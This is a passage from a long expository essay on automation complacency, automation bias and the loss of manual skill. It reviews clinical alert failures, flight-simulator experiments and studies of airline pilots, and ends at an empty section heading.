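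A trial on antibiotics did follow clinicians after the prompts ended. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, researchers tried three ways of discouraging inappropriate prescriptions among 248 primary care clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles. One was a prompt in the patient's electronic record to justify the prescription in writing. Another was a monthly email that told clinicians whether they were "a top performer".

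The email comparison had the lasting effect. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the researchers suggested that this may be because it did not rely on prompts in the record, and that careful prescribing may have become part of how doctors saw themselves. This fits the idea that a prompt works only while it is there. But inappropriate prescribing also fell in the control clinics, from 14% to 12%, which made any remaining benefit harder to see. A prompt that makes doctors justify what they are about to do also differs from a reminder to do something they have forgotten. Even if all the prompt's benefit vanished, doctors would only return to their baseline, which would not be a sign of harm.

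Reminders sometimes stop by accident. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes two that failed silently at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code without updating the reminder, which then failed for every patient who started the drug after that. The fault came to light only in February 2013, when Wright was demonstrating the system. His team then plotted the activity of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had also failed, for 850 days. They estimated that about 177,000 alerts did not appear, many of them repeats for the same child.

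Users were much quicker to notice alerts that should not have appeared. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with suggestions for mammograms and cholesterol tests, and many users reported the problem immediately.

The doctors may have stopped thinking about lead tests, or they may have been ordering them unprompted all along and so had little reason to notice that the reminder for two-year-olds had stopped. Counts of lead tests could show which explanation is right, which counts of alerts cannot do. The reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working throughout, so those ages provide a comparison. If testing of two-year-olds fell below its level from before the reminder existed, while testing at the other ages held steady, that would be good evidence that doctors had come to wait for the prompt.

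## Laboratory experiments on missed failures, 1993 to 2014

In a flight simulator, psychologists can make an automated monitor fail silently at a chosen moment, give the same events to people who have no monitor, and count how many in each group notice. Nobody ran this kind of test on Boston's broken lead reminder.

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found little sign of complacency in an early experiment. They gave people a simulated air traffic control task, some of them with an automated aid that suggested how to prevent collisions. The aid failed once early in a two-hour session and once late. According to Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, people responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, although a long run of good advice should have made them slower. However, watching for collisions was their only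 job, while pilots who reported complacency had usually been doing several things at once.

### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, therefore gave people more to do. Their 40 participants completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They used a joystick to stay on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions and dealt with most of them. When the routine missed one, participants were supposed to notice and respond.

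For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant. According to Prinzel, it caught either 87.5% of malfunctions (14 in every 16) or 56.25% (9 in every 16). For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

People using an automated routine whose reliability varied noticed about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people using one with constant reliability noticed about 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. The number of failures cannot explain it, because the variable routine caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, which is between the rates for the two constant routines. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistent reliability had made people less watchful.

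People with the worse of the two steady routines did about as badly as those with the better one, which is odd because the worse routine missed 7 of 16 malfunctions and so gave them little reason to trust it. Prinzel suggests an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who called it "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms an impression of something on first meeting it, when there is no reason to think hard about it, and doesn't revise the impression later. People have a reason to revise it if the routine suddenly gets worse after ten minutes, but may never have one if the routine is equally mediocre throughout.

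A second experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks. People who had only the automated routine to monitor detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. They could evidently read the display and recognize a malfunction, so the misses in the first experiment must have had something to do with the competing tasks. Without those tasks, people could watch the gauges without neglecting anything else.

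The vigilance decrement is an unlikely explanation for the misses, because time on watch alone did not produce them. Mackworth's observers did get worse with only a dial to watch, but the double jumps they had to detect were probably much easier to overlook than these failures.

Prinzel describes a follow-up by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) that moved the automated task's gauges from the side of the screen to the centre. People still monitored them poorly when the automation was consistently reliable, so the gauges' original position did not fully explain the problem.

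### The same events with and without an aid

The figures of 82% and 33% compare two kinds of automation, and neither shows what people would notice without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without automation on a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes this comparison in detail.

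Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with the symbol for their aircraft. They also had to press a coloured button when they passed a marker on the map and respond when gauges went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

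Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students without an aid faced the same events, so the unannounced ones were equally hard for both groups.

| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly, of 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Unannounced events noticed, of 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
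| All events handled correctly, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, and students without one noticed 97% of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the first group, but the scores in the table add up to 88.67 only if the figure is 59%.) The difference is strong evidence that having an aid caused omission errors. The experimenters counted any response to these six events as noticing, even a wrong one, so the 97% is not comparable with the unaided students' score on ordinary events, where only correct responses counted.

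The published abstract leads by saying that students without automation outperformed those who had it. That is true of the monitoring failures, but students with the aid did better by about five events across all 100, so the total hides their misses, as it did with the clerk's software.

Asked afterwards, these students estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They underestimated its reliability but still relied on it for much of the monitoring. Those who agreed that it had let them "off-load responsibility" missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44), though people who answer such a question at the end of a session may be describing what they did.

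Professional pilots made the same two kinds of mistake. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on computer screens, fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were also prone to remembering cues that they would have expected but that had not appeared. Pilots' accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether they checked. The experiment shows that experts miss automation failures, but because all of the pilots had automation, it does not show how many more failures they miss as a result of having it.

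Gawron recounts an experiment by Victor Riley in which people sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a marker. They could hand the sorting to an automated system. Only 35% to 50% of the students used the system at any one time, but they did not use it less after it failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the system for as long as it was failing. Sorting letters makes little use of a pilot's training, so the result is better evidence of pilots' habits with machines than of how they fly.

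### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two ways a person can depend on an alarm. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is doing nothing while it is silent. People who wait to be prompted are high in reliance, whether or not they act when prompted.

In Meyer's analysis, a sensible person's compliance with an alarm should depend on the chance that something is wrong when it sounds, which falls as false alarms increase. Their reliance on the alarm should depend on the chance that all is well when it is silent, which falls as misses increase. Designers usually trade one kind of error for the other, because a more sensitive alarm misses fewer problems but gives more false alarms.

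Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tried two such settings with student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on target while an imperfect alarm warned of aircraft that would pass within three miles. With two-level alarms, the settings produced these results for every 80 aircraft, 46 of them on a conflicting course:

| | Balanced setting | Sensitive setting |
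|---|---|---|
| Conflicts announced | 36 | 42 |
| Conflicts missed | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Chance that an alarm was right | 78% | 72% |
| Chance that silence was right | 71% | 82% |

The alarm was wrong about 20 of 80 aircraft at both settings, so only the kind of error changed. With the sensitive alarm, pilots complied less but kept the cursor on target better. Meyer's distinction predicts this, since pilots who can trust a silent alarm don't need to keep looking at the traffic. Each setting was tested in a separate experiment, so the comparison is less reliable than if pilots had been randomly assigned to the settings.

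More than half of the aircraft in this simulation were on a conflicting course, but real hazards are much rarer. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of faults and also sounds in 5% of cases without one. If one case in 1,000 has a fault, fewer than 2% of the alarms are real, but the alarm misses a fault only about once in 10,000 cases. When faults are this rare, a person who learns from experience will come to ignore the alarm when it sounds (low compliance) and trust it when it is silent (high reliance). The same clinician can therefore have alert fatigue and wait for prompts, dismissing almost every drug warning but assuming that a prescription is safe when no warning appears.

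Compliance and reliance are less separate in practice than in Meyer's analysis. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) indicates that misses reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduce both. People notice false alarms more easily than misses, and false alarms may make the whole device seem poor. If so, a miss does little to reduce a person's reliance on the device, even though that reliance is what makes the miss dangerous.

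People also adjust too little to unreliable warnings and aids. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students learned to discount invalid warnings somewhat but kept responding to them throughout the experiment. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier evidence that people may keep relying on a diagnostic aid after its accuracy falls below about 75%, when they would do better to ignore it.

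### How attention drifts away

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey combined these findings into a model of attention structured as a loop.

It begins with a person's inclination to leave the machine alone, which depends on the person (attitudes to technology, confidence in doing the job by hand), the machine (how reliable and consistent it is, how much of the job it does) and the situation (how many other tasks there are, who is responsible for the result).

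When other tasks compete for attention, the inclination may lead a person to look at the original information less often, which is complacency in the narrow sense. Or she may look at it but give it too little weight when it contradicts the machine, which is closer to automation bias.

As long as the machine works, the operator loses nothing by not checking it and has more time for her other tasks. Each hour without a failure therefore makes her next check a little less likely.

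When the machine then fails, the person has an incomplete or outdated picture of what is going on. She will likely either do nothing because no cue arrived or do the wrong thing because the cue was wrong, though she might still notice in time.

An operator who notices a failure trusts the machine less and goes back to checking it. If she misses the failure and it has no visible consequence, the machine seems to her to have worked as usual.

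The model accounts well for the second experiment of 1993, since nothing competes for attention when monitoring is the only task. It also explains why practice does not prevent complacency, because practice with a machine that seems to work strengthens it. The model is also consistent with the results for people who had the steady but poor routine. The routine's many failures should have taught them to check it, but they overlooked most of those failures and could not learn from the ones they missed.

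Skitka's experiment fits the model less well because it doesn't show the trade that the model describes. If the aid had freed students' attention for other work, those who had it should have kept the circle lined up more accurately than those without it. They were not significantly more accurate, and they found the tasks just as difficult. They may have used the spare attention to rest, or extra attention may not have helped with the joystick task.

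The evidence on personality is also hard to interpret. In a study that Gawron summarizes, Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave 40 students a questionnaire on their potential for complacency and split them at the middle score. The high scorers were worse at monitoring an automated system, as the model predicts, but they were also worse at a joystick task, which they did manually. Their scores correlated strongly (0.71) with a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as missing road signs, so the complacency questionnaire may partly measure ordinary absent-mindedness. Confidence in one's own monitoring seems to help. In Prinzel's 2002 study, it reduced complacency, but it also limited the ways people used automation to manage their workload.

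### When it makes sense not to check

In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, disputed the idea that a missed failure reveals complacency. He argued that nobody can look at everything at once, so an operator who checks each instrument exactly as often as they should will rarely check the most reliable one, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. Most of the experiments on missed failures had set no standard for how often operators should look.

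A simple calculation can supply the standard. Let *p* be the chance of a silent failure in any one case, *d* the chance that a check catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking then pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the clerk in the benefits office needs one minute to read a claim the software has not flagged, so *c* = 1. A missed deadline takes 1,000 minutes to fix, so *L* = 1,000. She spots 80% of the missed deadlines when she looks, so *d* = 0.8.

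If one unflagged claim in 1,000 has a missed deadline (*p* = 0.001), a check saves 0.001 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 0.8 minutes on average but takes one minute, so she should not check them. If one in 100 does (*p* = 0.01), a check saves eight minutes on average, so she should read every claim. The break-even point is *p* = 1/800, or 0.00125.

With the better software, 10,000 unflagged claims include ten missed deadlines. Reading every claim would take 10,000 minutes and save 8,000, so the clerk is right to read none. An experimenter who scored only missed failures would still record her detection rate as zero. With the worse software, the same number of claims includes 100 missed deadlines, and reading every claim would save 80,000 minutes, so reading none is a large mistake. Her behaviour and detection rate are the same in both offices, which differ only in *p*.

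The other terms matter as much. Checking is harder to justify when it takes time from urgent work, so Moray's argument explains the single-task result of 1993 as easily as the attentional model does. If the clerk had little else to do and a minute of her time were worth half as much, reading the claims would be worthwhile even with the better software, since 0.8 exceeds 0.5. If she lost the skill to recognise a missed deadline, so that *d* fell from 0.8 to 0.08, checking would no longer be worthwhile even with the worse software. Losing skill can therefore make it reasonable to skip checks that were once careless to skip, although the office is no safer as a result.

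Moray's argument shows only that infrequent checking can be rational. The clerk has to estimate *p*, and if she never reads unflagged claims, she learns only of the failures that someone complains about, so her estimate will tend to be too low. The person who decides whether to check may also not bear the loss. If a deadline is missed, the claimant might lose a month's rent while the clerk only has an awkward conversation. In a cockpit, where the loss is an aircraft, a check is worth making at almost any *p* unless it takes attention from something equally dangerous.

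Participants in laboratory experiments lose almost nothing by missing an event. The students in Skitka's experiment believed that the aid missed about a fifth of events, which would justify a great deal of checking if missing one mattered. But they were taking part for course credit, and a gauge they didn't respond to returned to normal by itself after ten seconds.

### An experiment to tell them apart

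To separate rational checking from complacency, an experimenter would have to fix all four terms and record each check. The screen could hide the gauges until the participant clicks on them, so that each click records a check. Each click would cost one point and each undetected failure 100 points, with points convertible into money. A failure once in 1,000 cases is too rare for a laboratory, but rates of 1% and 10% with a loss of 100 give the same expected savings, 0.8 and 8. A practice round with no automation would measure *d*. The experimenter would then tell participants the true failure rate, so that a wrong estimate of it could not explain how often they checked.

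A rational participant would rarely check when the failure rate was 1% and almost always check when it was 10%, from the first hour to the last. A complacent participant would check less and less at the 10% rate, although nothing had changed. The most revealing comparison would give half the participants a long run without failures before the 10% rate began, and tell everyone truthfully when it began. If that half then checked less than the others, the cause would be habit or misplaced trust, because checking would be equally worthwhile for both groups.

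The 1993 experiment bears on the dispute, although nobody designed it for that purpose. The poor steady routine missed 7 of 16 malfunctions and the good one missed 2, so by the calculation above, looking at the gauges was worth three and a half times as much with the poor routine. People did equally badly with both, which looks more like a failure to adjust than a sensible saving of effort.

*A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* concludes, by contrast, that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring seen in an earlier experiment. The paper works out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds that it is the same however reliable the automation is. By this standard, people in the earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they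 became more efficient over time. If growing trust had caused the poor monitoring, they should have become less efficient. The argument is good but not decisive, because people also get better at handling several tasks as they practise, and that improvement could hide a growing neglect of the automated one.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, came closer to the experiment the dispute requires. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many of them each participant looked up. Participants looked up too few. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least, but some who checked incompletely still avoided the error. Measuring complacency by what people checked rather than by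 what they missed answers one half of Moray's objection. It doesn't answer the other half, because the study used a complete check as the norm, and the benefit of a complete check does not always justify the effort.

Alberdi et al. object to the term "over-reliance" for a related reason. They argue that it suggests a mistaken explanation of why people make these errors, and leads organisations to choose training or new procedures when these do not address all the causes. For example, a course on complacency will not help the clerk if she is too busy to read unflagged claims.

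### How much the machine does

The experiments described so far used machines that watched for problems and, in some cases, recommended a response. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) examined whether it matters how much of the job a machine takes over. They combined 18 experiments that had compared different *degrees of automation*. The degree rises as a machine moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It also rises as the machine does more of the work within any one of these stages.

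With more automation, people and machines together performed better as long as everything worked, and people's workload fell, though less consistently. When the automation failed, a higher degree of automation was associated with worse performance and a poorer understanding of the situation. The harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. A display that marks which claims are near their deadline would therefore be safer than software that decides which claim to process next.

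The pattern across the 18 experiments supports Bainbridge's prediction that the machines that help most in normal operation leave people least prepared for a failure. It is also a reason to doubt that one design can both help in normal operation and prepare people for failures. But the evidence is coarse. The experiments used different tasks, and the researchers ranked their conditions by degree of automation and summarized the effects by statistical significance, which shows the direction of an effect much better than its size. "Failure performance" also combines two of the effects at issue here, because a person who does badly when the automation fails may have noticed the failure late, or noticed it at once and handled it poorly. A designer would address late detection with a better display and poor handling with practice.

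### Remedies

Telling people that a machine can fail has little effect by itself. Skitka's students had heard this warning before they began. In a second experiment, Skitka tried stronger measures with 144 students. Half of the crews had one person and half had two. Some crews were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some had a lesson on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

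None of these measures reduced omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, with no significant difference between conditions. The lesson did reduce commission errors, to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. The order to verify and the word on the screen did not reduce them.

The word "Verify" could hardly have prevented omission errors, because it appeared only alongside an instruction. When the aid missed an event, it gave no instruction, so anyone waiting for one saw no reminder to check.

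Adding a second person did not help either. Skitka had thought a co-pilot might double the chance of noticing an event, or might lead each person to make less effort. The co-pilots in this experiment shared responsibility for monitoring, but they also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which took much of their attention, as other tasks might in a real cockpit.

Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience the aid's failures during training and told the rest only that failures were possible. Those who had experienced failures later checked significantly more of the information, though still not all of it. The attentional model predicts this difference because experiencing a failure interrupts the growth of trust. It also predicts that the effect will wear off during a long run of good performance, but the experiment was short and had only 24 participants, so it could not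 show how soon.

Studies disagree about whether accountability reduces errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, told some students they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors of both kinds. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them.

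One explanation is that pilots are already accountable for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's request adds little, while students in a psychology laboratory normally aren't accountable for theirs. But the pilots who felt accountable may also have been more careful to begin with, and the researchers looked for this relationship only after the main comparison had failed. The relationship therefore does not show that a manager could produce the same care by making people feel responsible.

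The most direct remedy is to return the task to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used much the same simulation as in 1993, over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the automated monitoring by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had monitored poorly up to then did so. For the remaining participants, the task stayed automated throughout.

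All participants were poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had done it noticed significantly more failures than before, although the automation was running again. The benefit lasted for the rest of the experiment, which was less than an hour. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, and these participants had hardly had time to lose one, so the manual work probably restored the habit of looking for failures. An employer could easily copy the fixed schedule. Returning the task only to people who need it would require a running score of how well each person notices failures, but outside a laboratory nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed.

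## Pilots, accountants and the loss of practised skill, 2009 to 2022

Airline pilots use autopilots for decades, long enough to lose a skill. Since the warnings of 1980, many in the industry have suspected that pilots slowly get worse at flying by hand. But flying by hand takes several abilities, which may fade at different rates.

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal. Unlike them, airline pilots fly constantly, and might keep their thinking skills by following what the automation does.

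### What sixteen pilots could still do

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether airline pilots keep their flying skills when automation does much of the flying. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, volunteered for a session of about five hours in a NASA simulator. Each flew with a co-pilot who carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

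To test hand-eye skill, the researchers compared how well a programmed route was followed when the autopilot flew it, when the pilot flew it by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and when the pilot flew it by hand without one. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised at work without a flight director. On the arrival, pilots without one still went off course just once in 48 chances. They missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet five times in 48, the same as with the flight director, while the autopilot flights had one such miss. These differences were not statistically significant, though 16 pilots are too few to rule out a modest decline.

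The pilots had more trouble with speed. During missed approaches, a busy manoeuvre in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions in one hand-flown condition and on 2 of 32 in the other.

To test the thinking part of flying, the researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and automatically moves on to each new leg. Pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all 16 had once trained to do and none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. Most of the errors came later: four pilots never set the final course printed on the chart, seven misjudged the point where a missed approach should begin, three descended below the minimum altitude and six failed to fly the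 published heading after giving up the landing. Only one pilot made no errors.

Once the computer was off, nothing prompted the pilots to take these steps. They had to look at the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide when the next step was due. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". But some of the errors may have been lapses of prospective memory. Four pilots read an altitude on the chart and said it aloud, so they evidently knew what to do, but they failed to descend to it.

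The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and then made three instruments fail.

| Failure (16 pilots) | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed or neared a stall | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| False airspeed on every display | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

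Almost every pilot noticed these silent failures, unlike many participants in the laboratory experiments on complacency. The pilots were flying by hand in a test session, which probably made them watchful. They were worse at handling the failures than at noticing them. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who checked. When the airspeed readings failed, half of the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times, and one did so 13 times.

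Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, as researchers later had for endoscopists, so they could not measure deskilling directly. The evidence of decline is that the pilots reported thorough early training and little practice since. That is convincing for beacon navigation, which a pilot could not have qualified without, but weaker for puzzling instrument failures, because three of the 16 did not recall much early training in them.

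The paper's explanation is that pilots lose these skills when they stop following the flight in their heads. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the flight management computer on and 5% with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). But the researchers measured mind-wandering and errors in the same session, and a wandering mind can cause errors without any loss of skill. They would need to measure attention first and skill some years later to show that inattention causes a loss of skill.

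### Recent practice, or a different kind of pilot

If lack of practice causes the decline, pilots who have flown by hand recently should fly better. Ebbatson tested this in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009) with 66 short-haul Boeing 737 pilots who stayed on after their annual licence check. They flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and without autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Cloud then hid the runway, so they also had to fly a missed approach.

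All of them had just passed the check, but an examiner rated 22% as only tolerable, meaning that their flying was safe but not a model for others. They had flown an average of three approaches largely by hand in the previous month, ranging from none to ten. Pilots who had flown more of these held a steadier airspeed on the approach (a correlation of 0.44, after allowing for total flying hours). Recent practice accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how steadily pilots held their speed.

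Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than career experience of manual flying, but the gap is smaller than the thesis's counts suggest. The thesis lists 12 significant correlations with recent practice and six with career experience. Its p-values imply that it used one-sided tests for recent practice and two-sided tests for career experience, and one-sided tests make significance easier to reach. Only five of the 12 correlations would remain significant with two-sided tests. The airspeed result is one of those five, and career experience was related only to how pilots moved the controls, not to how accurately the aircraft flew. Still, both lists come from many measures, some of which would reach significance by chance.

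Within limits, pilots also choose when to switch the autopilot off. Those who fly well by hand may do it more often because they enjoy it or trust themselves, in which case their skill leads them to practise more. Some told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22", because flying by hand risked an error now and avoiding it risked losing the skill.

Comparing fleets avoids this problem, because the route network largely determines how often a pilot lands. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at one European airline. The captains had made about three landings in the past 30 days and the first officers about 17. The airline rostered randomly chosen pilots for the test so that confident volunteers would not skew the results upwards, though volunteers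 replaced two captains who fell ill.

Late in the simulated flight, the autopilot and flight director stopped working, and the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand. On average, the captains strayed more than twice as far from the ideal path as the first officers. Seven of the 27 captains went outside the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 first officers. A gap that large in failures would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, but the difference in average accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

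However, the captains were 20 years older on average and had left flight school 20 years earlier. They flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. Their latest simulator training had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. The study shows that the two groups differ, but it cannot separate the effect of practice from the effects of age, rank or aircraft.

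Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated the effects of rank and fleet by adding the two combinations missing from the earlier study, short-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Their 126 randomly selected pilots again flew an approach by hand. Fleet predicted accuracy better than anything else, and recent practice predicted it better than total experience or the time since flight school. So the long-haul captains in the earlier study probably did badly more because they flew long-haul than because they were older or more senior.

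Random selection makes the sample representative of the airline, but nobody assigned the pilots to fleets at random. Long-haul pilots flew a different aircraft and may have differed in other ways before they joined the fleet. An airline could settle the question by testing pilots in the same simulator just before they move to long-haul flying and a year later, and comparing them with colleagues tested at the same times who stay on short-haul routes. Ebbatson had proposed a similar study of pilots moving from older aircraft to highly automated ones.

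### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Haslbeck and colleagues cite two accidents as prominent signs of weak manual flying. The official investigations reached more specific findings, and neither established that a pilot had lost a skill he once had.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

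The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, cited inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to diagnose the stall. It attributed these partly to the lack of any training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. This is an example of never-skilling, because using the autopilot could not have eroded a skill that the co-pilots had never been taught. The autopilot did, however, let them work for years without that skill.

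Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three passengers died. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. He chose an autopilot setting that made the aircraft climb. When he pulled the throttles back to stop the climb, the automatic throttle switched to a mode that did not control speed, but he believed it was still doing so. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target before anyone reacted.

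The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It listed reliance on automation, along with fatigue and workload, among the likely reasons for the poor monitoring, which is evidence of complacency. The NTSB also cited inadequate training in visual approaches and judged that more manual flying on ordinary flights would have made the airline's pilots better at them. This comes close to a finding of deskilling, but it is a judgement about what practice would have achieved, and no earlier test of this pilot supports it.

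### What regulators found and advised

Two months after the San Francisco crash, a joint group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers completed a review of cockpit automation for the FAA. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) examined accident and incident reports, observers' records of ordinary flights, and interviews with airlines and trainers. More than 60% of the accident reports listed a manual handling error as a factor.

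The category behind that figure included wrong flap settings and missed taxiways as well as poor flying, and pilots made handling errors long before autopilots were common. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of accidents caused by lost skill. Almost every group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skill, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on it. The groups also disagreed about which skills make up manual flying.

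Trainers told the working group that some pilots learn the automated systems by "watching things happen" in basic simulators, and that when these pilots have to fly by hand, they wait for something to happen and then react. Their impression is anecdotal, like the training manager's letter about first officers from the L-1011, but it suggests that a pilot could hold an altitude well and still be slow to start a task unprompted, which a test of steering accuracy would not reveal.

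The group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise manual flying, and that training and checks cover it directly. The FAA had already issued a safety alert in January 2013 that encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions were suitable, on the grounds that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skill. A training rule that followed in November, with a deadline of 2019, requires airline pilots to practise hand-flown arrivals and departures, flight without reliable airspeed and recovery from full stalls in a simulator. The FAA addressed manual flying again in a 2017 safety alert and in a 2022 circular that treats manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation as parts of a single job.

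Unlike the alerts and the circular, which are advice, the training rule is binding. An older rule, also binding, requires airline pilots to make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, but a pilot can meet it with the autopilot on for most of each approach.

### How much practice is enough

None of these studies of airline pilots gave some pilots extra practice and then tested whether they improved. The case for regular practice rests on the correlations with recent flying, the differences between fleets and older research into forgetting. This evidence makes it likely that practice helps, but it does not show how much a pilot needs. Ebbatson's correlation, for example, describes a general trend and does not establish whether three manual approaches a month are enough.

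Two results suggest that the kind of practice matters. The pilots Haslbeck and colleagues tested all had four simulator sessions a year, but a quarter of the captains still went outside the licence limits. In the 747 study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training handled the three failures no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which does little to prepare pilots for others.

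The researchers recommend some extra hand flying without the flight director, and more frequent practice of navigation and diagnosis, for which a desktop simulator may be enough. Steering by hand while the computer navigates would exercise the skill that held up best, but not navigation or diagnosis, which had faded. They also suggest that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

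An airline could find out how much practice pilots need by randomly assigning long-haul pilots to no extra sessions, one a month or four a month, and testing them before and after six months. The tests would have to use unfamiliar problems, because a better score on familiar ones could mean only that pilots had rehearsed them. Trainers told the working group that the hand-flown exercises in regular checks are so well known that they may not measure underlying skill. Testing the pilots again some months after the extra sessions ended would show how quickly the benefit fades.

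### An accounting firm without its software

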